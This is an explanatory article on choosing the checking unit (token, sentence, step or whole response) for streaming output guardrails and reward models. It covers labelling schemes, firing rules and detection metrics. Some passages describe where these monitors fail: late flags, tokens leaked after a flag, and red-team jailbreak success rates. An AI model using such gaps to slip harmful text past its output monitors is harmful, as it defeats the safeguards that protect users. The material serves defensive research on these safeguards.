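# Choosing the unit of text at which oversight intervenes during generation

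## What the unit of intervention is

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and another system can inspect, stop or change that answer while the model is still writing. The unit of intervention is the amount of text the model writes before the other system steps in. It may be as small as a fragment of a word or as large as the complete answer. A smaller unit lets the system act earlier but gives it less text to judge. Developers face this choice when they filter harmful text, steer a model towards better answers, check its reasoning, rewrite its drafts or train it.

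### Writing one token at a time

The small pieces are tokens. Many tokens are whole words, but Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, list "Brit", "ce", "cod", "neo" and "redd" among the tokens of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. To produce a response, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. It draws one token from that distribution, appends it and starts again:

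yₜ ~ p( · | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),  t = 1, …, T

In this notation, x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t, and T is the position at which the response ends. The prefix is the text written so far, y₁ to yₜ. Any system that intervenes before T must decide from the prefix alone. *FreoStream* (2026), which proposes a filter for text in progress, says that such filters block harmless text on sensitive subjects and become less reliable against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) because they can't see the rest of the response.

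Waiting until T would supply the missing text. But chat products usually stream their output, so the user reads each token moments after the model writes it. Deleting a sentence from the screen is then too late, because the user may already have read or copied it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, count this among the risks of streaming. A check that runs only after the last token therefore cannot prevent exposure, as *PGuard* (2026), from an Alibaba research group, points out.

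Operators can hold text back until it passes a check, or release it immediately and block later text if the check fails. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock offers both. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default mode buffers one or more chunks of the response and scans them before sending them. The other mode sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so inappropriate text can reach the user before the scan ends, and the filter then blocks only later chunks. An operator who shows nothing until the response is complete keeps every option, including discarding the whole draft.

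### What an overseer can do

An overseer is any system that judges or changes a model's text. The main kinds are guardrails, reward models and correctors.

A guardrail is a classifier used to decide whether to show a text to the user or stop the model from writing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes two. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete response and writes a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe. Qwen3Guard-Stream has an added classification layer that gives a verdict at every token.

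A reward model gives text a numerical score for quality. In the common design, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number, r. They train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which a person preferred one, so that

P(the person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

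where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between two scores matters. Developers can use the scores to select among candidates. In best-of-N, for instance, the model writes N complete responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. They can also use the scores as rewards in training, adjusting the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. A training reward changes no existing text; it acts on the responses that the model will write afterwards.

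In an earlier method called Aligner, a corrector model rewrites another model's finished answer once. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects one sentence at a time. The corrector rewrites the newest sentence and puts the new version into the prefix, and the original model continues from there.

These are roles more than types of model. For example, the Qwen Team also used the guardrail Qwen3Guard-Gen as a reward model to supply feedback in training.

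### Label unit, checking unit and action unit

Authors often describe a system only as "token-level" or "sentence-level". These terms cover three units that a developer can choose separately. The label unit is the stretch of text to which a training label or reward applies. The checking unit is the text generated between consecutive checks by the overseer. The action unit is the stretch of text that an intervention blocks, replaces or selects.

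The output guardrail that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, uses different units for labelling, checking and acting. The label unit is the whole response, because the training examples are complete outputs, each labelled harmful or harmless. The checking unit is one token, because the guardrail gives a score after every token. The action unit is the rest of the response, because the system stops the stream once a score crosses a threshold but does not retract tokens already sent.

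To get token scores from whole-response labels, Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier to predict the final label from every prefix. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = λ · (next-token loss) + Σₜ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | first t tokens)),  summed over t = 1, …, T

Here y is 1 if the full output is harmful and 0 if it is not. BCE, binary cross-entropy, grows as the predicted probability moves away from y. The next-token loss, weighted by λ, guards against overfitting by also training the classifier to predict text. Because y labels the full output, a score at token 20 predicts whether the complete output will be harmful and is a poor measure of whether the first 20 tokens are harmful on their own.

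*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the later version of Anthropic's classifiers, gives the example of two texts that open with the same harmless words, one of which then turns harmful. Because the two texts have opposite labels, ordinary training pushes the score towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening. That score is a fair forecast but a poor basis for blocking, because the opening is harmless and a single flag blocks everything after it.

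Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) faced the same mismatch in *Kelp*. They had labels only for whole responses, but a single flagged token was to end the response. They warn that the simplest approach, training on the score at the last token, teaches a guardrail to be right only at the end, which encourages late flags. It also leaves the earlier scores unconstrained, so they can fluctuate and set off false alarms.

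*PGuard* shows how much the settings can differ from one another. Its labels apply to segments, short stretches of text with a meaning of their own, because a whole-response label does not locate the risk and labelling every token costs too much. Some versions of the guardrail keep a memory, which they update at every token. To save computation, the operator can set any version to report a score only once every p tokens. The application then determines whether a flag triggers a report, interrupts the generation or redirects it.

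A judgement and the action that should follow it are separate events. *FreoStream* represents them separately as a verdict rₜ (safe or unsafe) and an action aₜ (continue or block). While outside testers were attacking Anthropic's first system, an implementation error let them receive up to 128 tokens after the guardrail had flagged the output. One tester's report appeared to show a complete break of the safeguards until Sharma and colleagues found the error.

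Reward models can mix units in the same way. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reviews ways to train fine-grained scores using labels for each step of a solution, for single tokens, or for outcomes alone, from which a model can still learn to score every token.

| System | Label unit | Checking unit | Action unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Whole response | One token | Rest of the response |
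| Cunningham and colleagues, exchange classifier | Prompt and response together | A batch of tokens | Rest of the response |
| *PGuard* | Segment | One token, or p tokens | Set by the application |
| Lou and colleagues | Sentence | Sentence | That sentence |

### The checking schedule

Yu and colleagues give the checking unit an exact form. A checking schedule is a list of the positions at which the guardrail looks:

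Γ(y) = (γ₁, γ₂, …, γ_K),  with 1 ≤ γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γ_K ≤ T

Each position must be a stopping time, a term from probability theory for a moment that can be recognised when it arrives, using only what has happened so far. The model need not stop writing at that moment. The rule "check after each full stop" meets this requirement, but "check just before the first harmful word" does not, because it depends on text the model has not yet written.

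At one extreme lies the schedule (1, 2, …, T), with a check at every token and T checks in all. At the other lies (T), a single check at the end. To place sentences in between, Yu and colleagues define a boundary test b, which equals 1 when the prefix has just reached the end of a sentence and 0 otherwise. Each check falls at the first position after the previous check where a sentence or the whole response ends:

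τᵢ = the smallest t > τᵢ₋₁ for which b(y₁, …, yₜ) = 1 or t = T,  starting from τ₀ = 0

Other tests give the other units. If b is always 1, the formula gives the token schedule, and if b is always 0, only the final check remains. A test that equals 1 at every p-th token divides the text into fixed-length blocks, regardless of meaning, with checks at p, 2p, 3p and so on up to T. A test for line breaks divides a worked solution into reasoning steps.

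At each check, the guardrail estimates the probability that the text is unsafe. The system releases the text if the estimate is below a threshold and otherwise blocks or revises it. Even a sentence-level guardrail reads the prompt and the whole prefix at each check, not just the latest sentence. If a sentence ends at position 100, a guardrail with a token schedule and one with a sentence schedule can evaluate the same text there, but the one with the token schedule has also checked the text at positions 98 and 99.

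### What "sentence" and "step" mean

The formula doesn't specify the boundary test, and authors define it very differently. Yu and colleagues' splitter ends a "sentence" at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. It makes no exception for decimals, abbreviations, web addresses or code, so it splits "3.5" in two. The responses they used to estimate delay averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, or about 10 tokens per chunk, which is closer to the length of a clause than to that of a sentence in ordinary prose.

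Yin and colleagues, who compare units of reward for training, also cut their "sentences" at commas, as well as at colons, semicolons and line breaks. They treat segments, which begin wherever the next token is hard for the model to predict, as a finer unit than these sentences. Yet their segments can run to around twenty tokens, twice the length of the average "sentence" in *SentGuard*.

"Step" can refer to an even wider range of units. In descriptions of generation, a decoding step is one token. Lou and colleagues use "step by step" to describe correcting text sentence by sentence. A process reward model scores each reasoning step, which typically ends with a double line break or a special marker, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The amount of reasoning in each step therefore depends on how the model formats its reasoning.

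The term "outcome reward model", the counterpart of "process reward model", is also used inconsistently. It suggests a single score for the finished response, and some authors use it for any model that predicts whether a response is correct. The version that the book treats as standard scores every token, because it is trained with the final answer's label copied onto each token of the response. Two papers with the same unit in their titles may therefore use different units, so it is safer to compare their results by the splitting rule and the average number of tokens between checks.

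### One response on several schedules

Suppose a user has three boxes of a dozen eggs, has broken four eggs, and asks how many are left. The model replies on two lines:

> Three boxes hold 38 eggs, all told. Four broke.
> That leaves 34.

Three dozen is 36, so the model's "38" is an error, which carries through to its answer. If each word, number, punctuation mark and line break counts as one token, the response has 17 tokens, and "38" is the fourth.

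| Checking unit | Positions of the checks | What the overseer has read when it first meets "38" | Tokens written since "38" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1, 2, 3, …, 17 | Three boxes hold 38 | 0 |
| Block of five tokens | 5, 10, 15, 17 | Three boxes hold 38 eggs | 1 |
| "Sentence" that may end at a comma | 6, 9, 12, 17 | Three boxes hold 38 eggs, | 2 |
| Ordinary sentence | 9, 12, 17 | Three boxes hold 38 eggs, all told. | 5 |
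| Reasoning step | 13, 17 | The whole first line | 9 |
| Whole response | 17 | Both lines | 13 |

An overseer that checks after every token has nothing to judge at the first three checks, and at the fourth it sees a number but not what the number counts. The block checks happen to catch the error early, but the next two fall mid-sentence, after "Four" and after "That leaves". At the end of the first ordinary sentence, the overseer has a complete claim to compare with the prompt, and the model has not yet built on it. The same is true at the end of the first reasoning step, when the overseer can also see the statement about the broken eggs. By the last token, the model has subtracted four from 38, so a corrector has to change two numbers on two lines, compared with one number at token 9.

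## Stopping harmful text at any token

A guardrail that checks a response after every token must score every prefix, so a 500-token response needs 500 scores. Running an ordinary classifier from scratch each time would process the opening words 500 times. Token-level guardrails produce all the scores in a single pass over the text. Their developers still need training labels for unfinished text and a rule for when a score is high enough to stop the response.

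### One score for every prefix

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In the models that power chatbots, the hidden state at position t depends only on the prompt and the tokens up to t. A small classifier that reads this state therefore judges the prefix that ends there. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a guardrail of this kind that they developed at the company Astroware AI. Its classifier is a single linear layer:

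pₜ = softmax(W hₜ + b), taking the entry for "unsafe"

Here hₜ is the last layer's hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers, and W and b are learned weights. They produce two raw scores, one for safe and one for unsafe, which softmax turns into probabilities. In live use, each new token adds one hidden state and one pₜ. The developers' earlier filter for prompts, HaloGuard 1.0, writes its verdict as text, and doing so at every token would multiply the computation by the length of the verdict.

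The hidden states can come from a separate guard model or from the model that is writing. HaloGuard 2.0 and Qwen3Guard-Stream are separate models that process the text as it is written. Kelp, ADTGuard and the probes (small classifiers trained on another model's hidden states) in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reuse hidden states that the protected model has already computed. This ties the guardrail to that model, though its training text can come from elsewhere. Li, Wu and colleagues trained Kelp for Qwen3-8B on responses by the larger Qwen3-14B, and it worked almost as well as when trained on Qwen3-8B's own responses. Training on responses by a Llama model worked notably less well.

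Some classifiers read more than one hidden state. Anthropic's probe reads all layers at once. ADTGuard (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) picks four layers afresh at each token and, like Kelp, keeps a running memory of the evidence.

Li, Wu and colleagues tested what the memory contributes, using F1, the standard score for such classifiers. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and R is recall, the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags. They computed it once from the verdict at the last token and once as "streaming F1", which counts a response as flagged if the classifier flags it at any token. On prompts from the WildGuard safety dataset, adding the memory to a simple classifier raised last-token F1 from 0.24 to 0.84 but streaming F1 only from 0.50 to 0.51. The early scores were still unreliable, and improving them required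 different training targets.

### Labelling the harmful words

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete responses only. It correctly passed 93% of harmless responses when it read them whole, but only 63% when it had to judge every prefix, even after they had tuned the stopping rule.

Their remedy was FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses with a label on every token. They first tried two ways of finding the harmful words directly. One compared the probabilities that a censored and an uncensored version of the same model gave each word, and the other asked a strong language model to point the words out. Neither gave labels they considered reasonable. They settled on a rule of thumb:

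1. A language model labels each sentence of the response as harmful or harmless.
2. Responses whose sentence labels contradict the label of the whole are dropped.
3. In each harmful sentence, the nouns, verbs and adjectives count as harmful. All other words count as harmless.

The guardrail they trained on these labels is the Streaming Content Monitor. During training it has two classifiers, one that scores each token and one that scores the complete response from its last token. An extra term in the loss keeps the two consistent by pushing up

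1 − c_response + c_response · c_token

where c_response is the score for the whole response and c_token is the highest score of any single token. The expression is low only when the response looks harmful and no token does. The response classifier is then discarded, and the token classifier works alone.

On the tenth of FineHarm set aside for testing, the largest version reached an F1 of 97.5, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens, and the average stop came after 18%. That average is measured from the start of the response, so it doesn't show how far the stop was from the onset, the point where the response first becomes harmful. FineHarm's harmful responses average 21 sentences, and nearly half of those sentences are harmful, spread fairly evenly through the response. A stop after 18% falls around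 the fourth sentence, which could easily come after the first harmful one.

The labels are also a weak standard for judging timing. If a harmful sentence mentions a kitchen, "kitchen" gets a harmful label. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a competing test, argues that such heuristic labels are too unreliable to serve as ground truth for where the harm begins. Li, Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that parts of speech miss much of what makes a text harmful.

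### Sampling what could come next

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team derived the labels for Qwen3Guard-Stream from possible continuations of each prefix. They took responses already labelled unsafe or controversial, cut each one off after every token, and had several language models write continuations. Their full-response guardrail, Qwen3Guard-Gen, then classified each completed text. A prefix became a candidate for an unsafe or controversial label if at least 85% of its completions were classified as either. In a pilot, this threshold agreed well with human labels.

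Taken alone, this test blames tokens too early. If a user asks for something dangerous and the response begins "Sure, here is", most continuations may well be harmful although nothing harmful is on the page yet. So a second language model judged each candidate prefix as it stood, under instructions not to guess what would follow. The label is

tokenᵢ is the onset if i is the first position where (share of bad completions ≥ 85%) and (judge finds the prefix unsafe)

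and every token from there on takes the label of the whole response. Because both conditions must hold, a prefix that alarms the judge but usually ends harmlessly stays labelled safe.

To test the guardrail's timing, the Qwen Team had people mark where unsafe content began. Annotators agree poorly about single tokens, so they marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence instead, and the team dropped the responses on which they disagreed. In 813 final answers, the guardrail's first flag fell inside the marked sentence about 86% of the time. Another 569 samples also included the model's reasoning, which is less structured than its answers. In about 67% of these, the guardrail detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens.

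### Writing the onset into the training text

A developer who decides where the onset goes doesn't have to estimate it. Lenin and colleagues define the onset as the first character of the earliest passage that makes a response unsafe. Every token before it is labeled 0, and every token from it onwards is labeled 1. If a response opens with a refusal but then explains an unsafe procedure anyway, the onset is where the procedure begins. Tokens within 16 positions of such a switch count three to five times as much in training, because they determine when the guardrail fires.

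The developers obtained their onsets in two ways. For the first 478,532 training responses, a language model quoted the first unsafe passage, and the developers located the quotation in the text. Only 2.2% of the unsafe responses had any harmless text before that passage, so a guardrail trained on them could do well by classifying the prompt alone. This guardrail did that, and in a test on responses that turned harmful partway, its median first flag came 40 tokens before the onset.

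For the second phase, the developers generated 106,043 new responses. In about half of the unsafe ones, they generated a harmless opening and a harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harmful text began. They also paired each safe response with an unsafe one that answered the same prompt in similar words. In an earlier attempt, they had relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. This halved the false alarms but lowered recall by 17 points, because without the counterparts the guardrail began to classify whole topics as safe.

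The released model is an equal average of the weights from the two phases. On six public test sets with 12,347 responses, its average F1 was 83.6, up from 72.8 after the first phase. It missed 19.5% of the harmful responses and flagged 14.3% of the harmless ones. These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance because the developers chose the trigger thresholds on the same test sets, although choosing them on one half and scoring the other half still gave an average F1 of 83.3. The developers also used the first model's errors on those sets as seeds for the second phase, and splitting the sets in half does not correct for that.

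Averaging the weights also lowered recall on responses that turn harmful partway. In an earlier round of the work, recall on these responses was 47.6% with the equal average and 72.6% with the second-phase model alone, though the average F1 on the public sets was higher with the equal average (81.0 versus 76.3). A correct verdict at any point counts on those sets, so a developer who selects a model by its F1 there may lose some of the early detection that token checks are meant to provide.

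### Learning from labels on whole responses

Most safety datasets label only the complete response or exchange. The simplest way to use them is to copy that label onto every token, and Wei and colleagues measured the resulting errors on 1,000 responses, 467 of them harmless. With copied labels, their guardrail raised 137 false alarms and missed 10 harmful responses. With their own refined targets, false alarms fell to 38 and misses rose to 31.

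They refine the targets during training, which makes five passes through the data. In the first pass, every token of a harmful response has the target 1. After each pass, they look at where the classifier's own score rose along the response, and they turn those rises into a profile cₜ that climbs from 0 to 1. The next target mixes the label with the profile:

qₜ = β + (1 − β) · cₜ

with β falling from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and finally 0. Suppose the scores on four tokens are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The score rises by 0.2 at the second token and by 0.6 at the fourth, which are 25% and 75% of the total rise, so the profile is 0, 0.25, 0.25, 1. At β = 0.5 the targets are 0.5, 0.625, 0.625, 1, and at β = 0 they equal the profile. In one training example, the average target over the first quarter of the response fell from 1 to 0.06. The method has no outside check on the onset, however. If the score jumps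 at a harmless word in a harmful response, the next target will jump there too.

Kelp assumes that a harmful response starts out harmless, turns harmful once and stays harmful. Li, Wu and colleagues use a training loss that pushes the scores of the first ten tokens towards "harmless" and those of the last ten towards the response's label. In between, one penalty discourages the score from changing and another discourages it from falling. With this loss and the memory together, streaming F1 on the WildGuard prompts reached 0.83. Without the memory, it was 0.41, below the simple classifier's 0.50.

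Kelp's first anchor assumes that a response begins safely, which is wrong for any response that is harmful from its opening words. Such responses made up 98% of the unsafe text in HaloGuard's first training phase, and much of that text came from models with weakened safety training. Kelp's assumption probably fits better when the protected model tends to begin with a caveat or a restatement of the question.

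Li, Wu and colleagues tested Kelp on text written by the models it was meant to protect. For their benchmark, StreamGuardBench, ten open models answered prompts from four safety datasets, and another language model labelled the 268,000 responses. Substituting a refusal for every response that Kelp flagged cut the share of harmful responses from 16.5% to 2.0%. Using only Kelp's verdict at the last token cut it to 3.1%.

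Wei and colleagues report much lower scores for Kelp than Kelp's paper does. On the WildGuard part of StreamGuardBench, they report a streaming F1 of 60 for Kelp and 86 for ADTGuard. They attached both to the base version of Qwen3-8B, whereas the 0.83 in Kelp's paper comes from the version trained to follow instructions. ADTGuard's 26-point lead therefore may not carry over to the chat models that operators deploy.

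### Averaged scores and a weighted loss

Anthropic's probes also learn from labels on whole exchanges, and Cunningham and colleagues handle the mismatch through the loss. They first average the probe's raw score over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot decide the result. The averaged score z̄ₜ is 0 at even odds and negative when the text looks harmless. The loss then gives each position a weight that grows with its score:

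loss = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)),  wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1.

In a harmful exchange with just two positions, a harmless opening might score −4 and a harmful passage 3. Both are labeled "harmful", so the opening has an error of 4.02 and the passage an error of 0.05. A plain average would be 2.03, nearly all of it from the opening, and training would push the opening's score up. The weighted loss is only 0.05 because the passage weighs about 1,100 times as much as the opening, so the opening's low score adds almost nothing to it. In a harmless exchange with the same two scores, the 3 would be a false alarm, and its error of 3.05 would get almost all the weight.

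Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired attackers tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and variants without the averaging, the weighting or both did worse. They counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, so this success rate doesn't measure how early the probe caught an attack. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. In Anthropic's production system, a high probe score sends the exchange to a second classifier, so a false alarm by the probe doesn't necessarily block anything.

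### When to fire

The simplest rule is to stop the response when pₜ crosses a threshold, but if the threshold is low, a single spike on a harmless word is enough to trigger a stop. Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore requires two flagged tokens in a row. The Streaming Content Monitor stops at the k-th flagged token, even if the flagged tokens are not consecutive. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li, Sheng and colleagues suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support, where false alarms annoy users.

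Any rule that waits for more tokens can miss an answer that has too few. A user might ask whether to stop taking an essential medicine and get the reply "Yes". Lenin and colleagues accepted only rules that can fire on a harmful response of one to three tokens. They combined two conditions:

t* = the first t for which pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ and pₜ ≥ 0.70

The first condition catches a short answer to which the guardrail assigns a very high score. The second catches a gradual drift in which no single score is extreme. Once the rule has fired, later low scores do not reverse the decision.

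The table applies four rules to invented scores. The last rule averages the latest 16 probabilities and starts at token 16.

| Response | One token at 0.70 | Two in a row at 0.70 | HaloGuard 2.0's rule | Average of 16 at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, 40 tokens: 0.05 throughout, but 0.85 at token 12 | False alarm at 12 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Harmless, 40 tokens: 0.05 throughout, but 0.98 at token 12 | False alarm at 12 | Silent | False alarm at 12 | Silent |
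| Harmful, one token: 0.99 | Fires at 1 | Misses it | Fires at 1 | Misses it |
| Turns harmful at token 21: 0.05 before, 0.75 from then on | Fires at 21 | Fires at 22 | Fires at 22 | Fires at 31 |

The average avoids both false alarms, but it fires ten tokens late on the drifting response and cannot catch the one-token answer. Filling the empty places with zeros so it could start earlier would not help, because three harmful tokens at 0.99 would average only 0.19. Lenin and colleagues point out that this failure barely lowers F1, because test sets contain few such short answers. Their multilingual version needs three tokens in a row at 0.675, so it can't flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens.

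A long window makes more sense for Anthropic's purpose because usable instructions for making a weapon take many tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues expect consistent evidence of harm across them. In live use, they replace the window with a running average that gives older tokens progressively less weight and requires storing only one number.

### What token checks catch, and where they misfire

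Token checks are most useful when a response starts safely and then turns harmful. For example, the Streaming Content Monitor reacted to the "However" in a response that first called poaching illegal and then gave a step-by-step guide. Defences that act only at the start miss such changes. Li, Wu and colleagues compared Kelp with SafeDecoding, a method that changes how the model selects tokens. They observed that SafeDecoding affected only the first one or two tokens, and 14.4% of responses remained harmful, compared with 2.0% with Kelp.

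ADTGuard holds each token back until it passes the check, but if the score crosses the threshold ten tokens after the harmful text begins, the user has already seen those ten. Lenin and colleagues advise operators who can't accept any leak on the most severe subjects to hold back a short buffer of tokens.

The false alarms often come from single words. HaloGuard's first version fired on "coke" meaning the drink, "shoot" meaning photography, and "kill the lights". It also flagged legitimate answers close to the edge of a policy, such as an explanation of a type of software attack for defenders. Other false alarms come from the prompt. In an intermediate version, 37% of the false alarms came within the first three tokens, before the response contained much. Some prefixes are ambiguous to any reader. For example, "To synthesise this compound, you would first need" could lead to a refusal, a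 textbook overview or a recipe.

Researchers disagree about how often established guardrails fire too soon. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a rival system, human annotators marked the first harmful token in 300 responses. The Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream both tended to stop before the human marks, which the paper links to trigger words. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Qwen Team's 86%, because the two tests measure different things. If the harmful word comes last in a sentence, a flag on the first word counts as a hit in the Qwen Team's test but as premature in the *NExT-Guard* test. The harmful passage was also easy to locate in the 300 responses. Neither test used harmless responses, so neither measures how often a guardrail interrupts text that would have stayed safe.

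The *SingProbe Technical Report* proposes a benchmark that includes harmless prefixes followed by harmless continuations, to test whether the guardrail avoids triggering at any point. A guardrail that reacts to the prompt or to early trigger words would fail this test, even though it might score well on harmful responses.

Yu and colleagues, who developed the sentence-level guardrail SentGuard, argue that token-level decisions are unstable and cause frequent false alarms because they rely on fragments of meaning. A comparison by Wei and colleagues gives this claim limited support. They fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Stream and SentGuard on the same data and tested them on three public test sets, with Qwen3Guard-Stream checking each token and SentGuard each sentence. Qwen3Guard-Stream had the higher streaming F1 on all three, by 0.5 to 2.7 points.

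## Checking each sentence or the finished response

A guardrail that waits for the last token checks the response once, with the full text available. A guardrail that runs after each sentence checks several times with only the text so far, but it can stop the response early and seldom has to check an incomplete phrase. It is hard to tell from the published scores whether the sentence is a better unit than the token, because the guardrails that researchers compare were also trained on different data.

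### One verdict on the finished response

Llama Guard, which Meta introduced in 2023, is a language model that receives a list of risk categories and a conversation, then writes a verdict on the prompt or the response. WildGuard, from 2024, also reports whether the response is a refusal. Lenin and colleagues point out that a refusal and a harmful answer can follow the same prompt but need opposite labels.

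Qwen3Guard-Gen works in a similar way. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the model's instructions contain a safety policy, eight categories of harm and the conversation. The model writes one line each for the verdict, the categories and whether the response is a refusal. Its "controversial" verdict is for text that some policies allow and others forbid. To find examples of such text, the Qwen Team trained a strict and a lenient model on one half of their data and looked for texts in the other half that the two models gave different verdicts. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

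An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), and the better choice depends on the policy. On Safe-RLHF, a set of questions and answers with human safety labels, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 70.5 in strict mode and 64.2 in loose mode. On XSTest, which contains responses to harmless prompts that sound risky, loose mode scores slightly higher, at 93.7 against 92.1.

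All three guardrails read the response because the prompt is a poor predictor of whether the response will be harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open models answer about 6,000 prompts. The prompts' sources labelled 53% of them malicious, but only 8.5% led to a harmful response from at least one model, and only 18 prompts did so from all seven.

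They then fine-tuned five classifiers on the prompts and responses, and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.04 on their data. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.05 when they withheld the response and 0.885 when they supplied it. The other four classifiers scored higher with the prompt alone, but adding the response still raised their scores by 0.19 to 0.31.

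### Releasing only checked sentences

Yu and colleagues built SentGuard on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It first writes a verdict of safe, uncertain or unsafe, so that the system can act without waiting for the evidence that follows. The evidence covers what the response is doing, how high the risk is and which categories apply. SentGuard's instructions specify that the response may be incomplete and that it should judge the response, not the user's question. The main tests counted "uncertain" as unsafe.

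New text first enters a buffer hidden from the user. Each time the model completes a "sentence" (a chunk of about ten tokens that ends at a comma or other punctuation), SentGuard reads the prompt and everything written up to that point. Meanwhile, the model writes the next chunk into the buffer. The table shows what happens if the third chunk is harmful and each check takes as long as writing one chunk.

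| Period | The model writes | SentGuard reads | Verdict | The user sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chunk 1 | Nothing yet | None | Nothing |
| 2 | Chunk 2 | Prompt and chunk 1 | Safe | Chunk 1 |
| 3 | Chunk 3 | Prompt and chunks 1–2 | Safe | Chunks 1–2 |
| 4 | Chunk 4 | Prompt and chunks 1–3 | Unsafe | Chunks 1–2 |

After the fourth period, the system can discard chunks 3 and 4 and stop, replace them with a refusal, or have the model continue with general safety information only. The user never sees the harmful chunk, although the model had already written the one after it.

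The buffer provides this protection, and it works with other checking units. The Qwen Team, for instance, combined their token-level guardrail with a 40-token buffer in a system that rolls back unsafe text. Without a buffer, a sentence-level guardrail would expose more text than a token-level one, since the user would have read the harmful sentence before the check began.

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) examines whether to check each chunk before or after releasing it, using a much simpler guardrail that searches for fixed patterns. Each rule has two patterns, such as the whole words "color" and "shape", and blocks the response once both have appeared. If the system released each chunk before checking it, the chunk with the second word would already be on the user's screen when the rule blocked the response. The two words may also be far apart, so a guardrail that rereads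 only a fixed number of earlier characters with each new chunk can miss a match. SentGuard avoids this by rereading the whole prefix, and Frost's guardrail does so by storing how far each pattern has matched.

Frost's example also shows that where a chunk ends can change whether the guardrail blocks it. "Color" at the end of a chunk matches the first pattern, but the match disappears if the next chunk begins with "s" and makes the word "colors". The guardrail can check only the text it has, so it blocks a chunk that ends in "shape" even though it would have passed the same text if the chunk had ended one letter later, in "shapes". Chunks that end at punctuation avoid most of these cases, which is an advantage over fixed-length blocks.

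### Training on unfinished responses

Guardrails for finished responses are not built to judge partial ones, so Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a dataset of about 61,500 examples, of which 8,900 are complete conversations and the rest are prefixes cut from them. Some conversations come from Aegis 2.0, an existing safety dataset. For the others, the researchers generated potentially harmful questions and collected safe and unsafe answers from language models. Many responses include the model's reasoning as well as its final answer.

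In every unsafe response, an annotation marks the first sentence with evidence of harm. The prefixes cluster around that point:

- Up to two prefixes end before the marked sentence. One stops just short of it and the other somewhere earlier, and both have the label "safe".
- Up to three prefixes end with the marked sentence or one of the two chunks after it. These have the label "unsafe", as does the complete response.

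If a response has ten chunks and the harm begins in the fifth, the safe prefixes end at chunk 4 and at one of chunks 1 to 3. The unsafe prefixes end at chunks 5, 6, 7 and 10. A safe response contributes one early prefix and its full text. These examples train the guardrail not to flag a response before the harm starts and to flag it soon afterward.

Training has two stages. SentGuard first learns from complete conversations alone, and then from both kinds of example, with the loss

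loss = loss on complete conversations + λ · loss on prefixes

where Yu and colleagues set λ to 4. The first term keeps the guardrail accurate on finished responses. The second prepares it for the text it will meet in use.

### Three measures of early detection

An ordinary F1 score does not show when a guardrail reacted. Yu and colleagues reveal each response one chunk at a time and record f, the number of the first chunk at which the guardrail flags the text. If it never does, f is infinite. They report three measures:

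Detection within k sentences = share of unsafe responses with f ≤ k

Mean first detection sentence = average of f over the unsafe responses that the guardrail flags at some point

Streaming false-positive rate = share of safe responses that the guardrail flags at any prefix

The mean leaves out the responses that the guardrail misses, so a guardrail can improve its mean by missing difficult cases. Suppose one guardrail flags nine responses at chunk 2 and a tenth at chunk 20, for a mean of 3.8. Another guardrail that flags the same nine at chunk 2 but misses the tenth has a mean of 2.

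The first two measures also count from the start of the response, regardless of where the harm begins. If the harm begins in chunk 8, a flag at chunk 2 is premature, but it counts as detection within two sentences. StreamSafe's annotations would allow a count from the first harmful sentence, but neither measure uses them.

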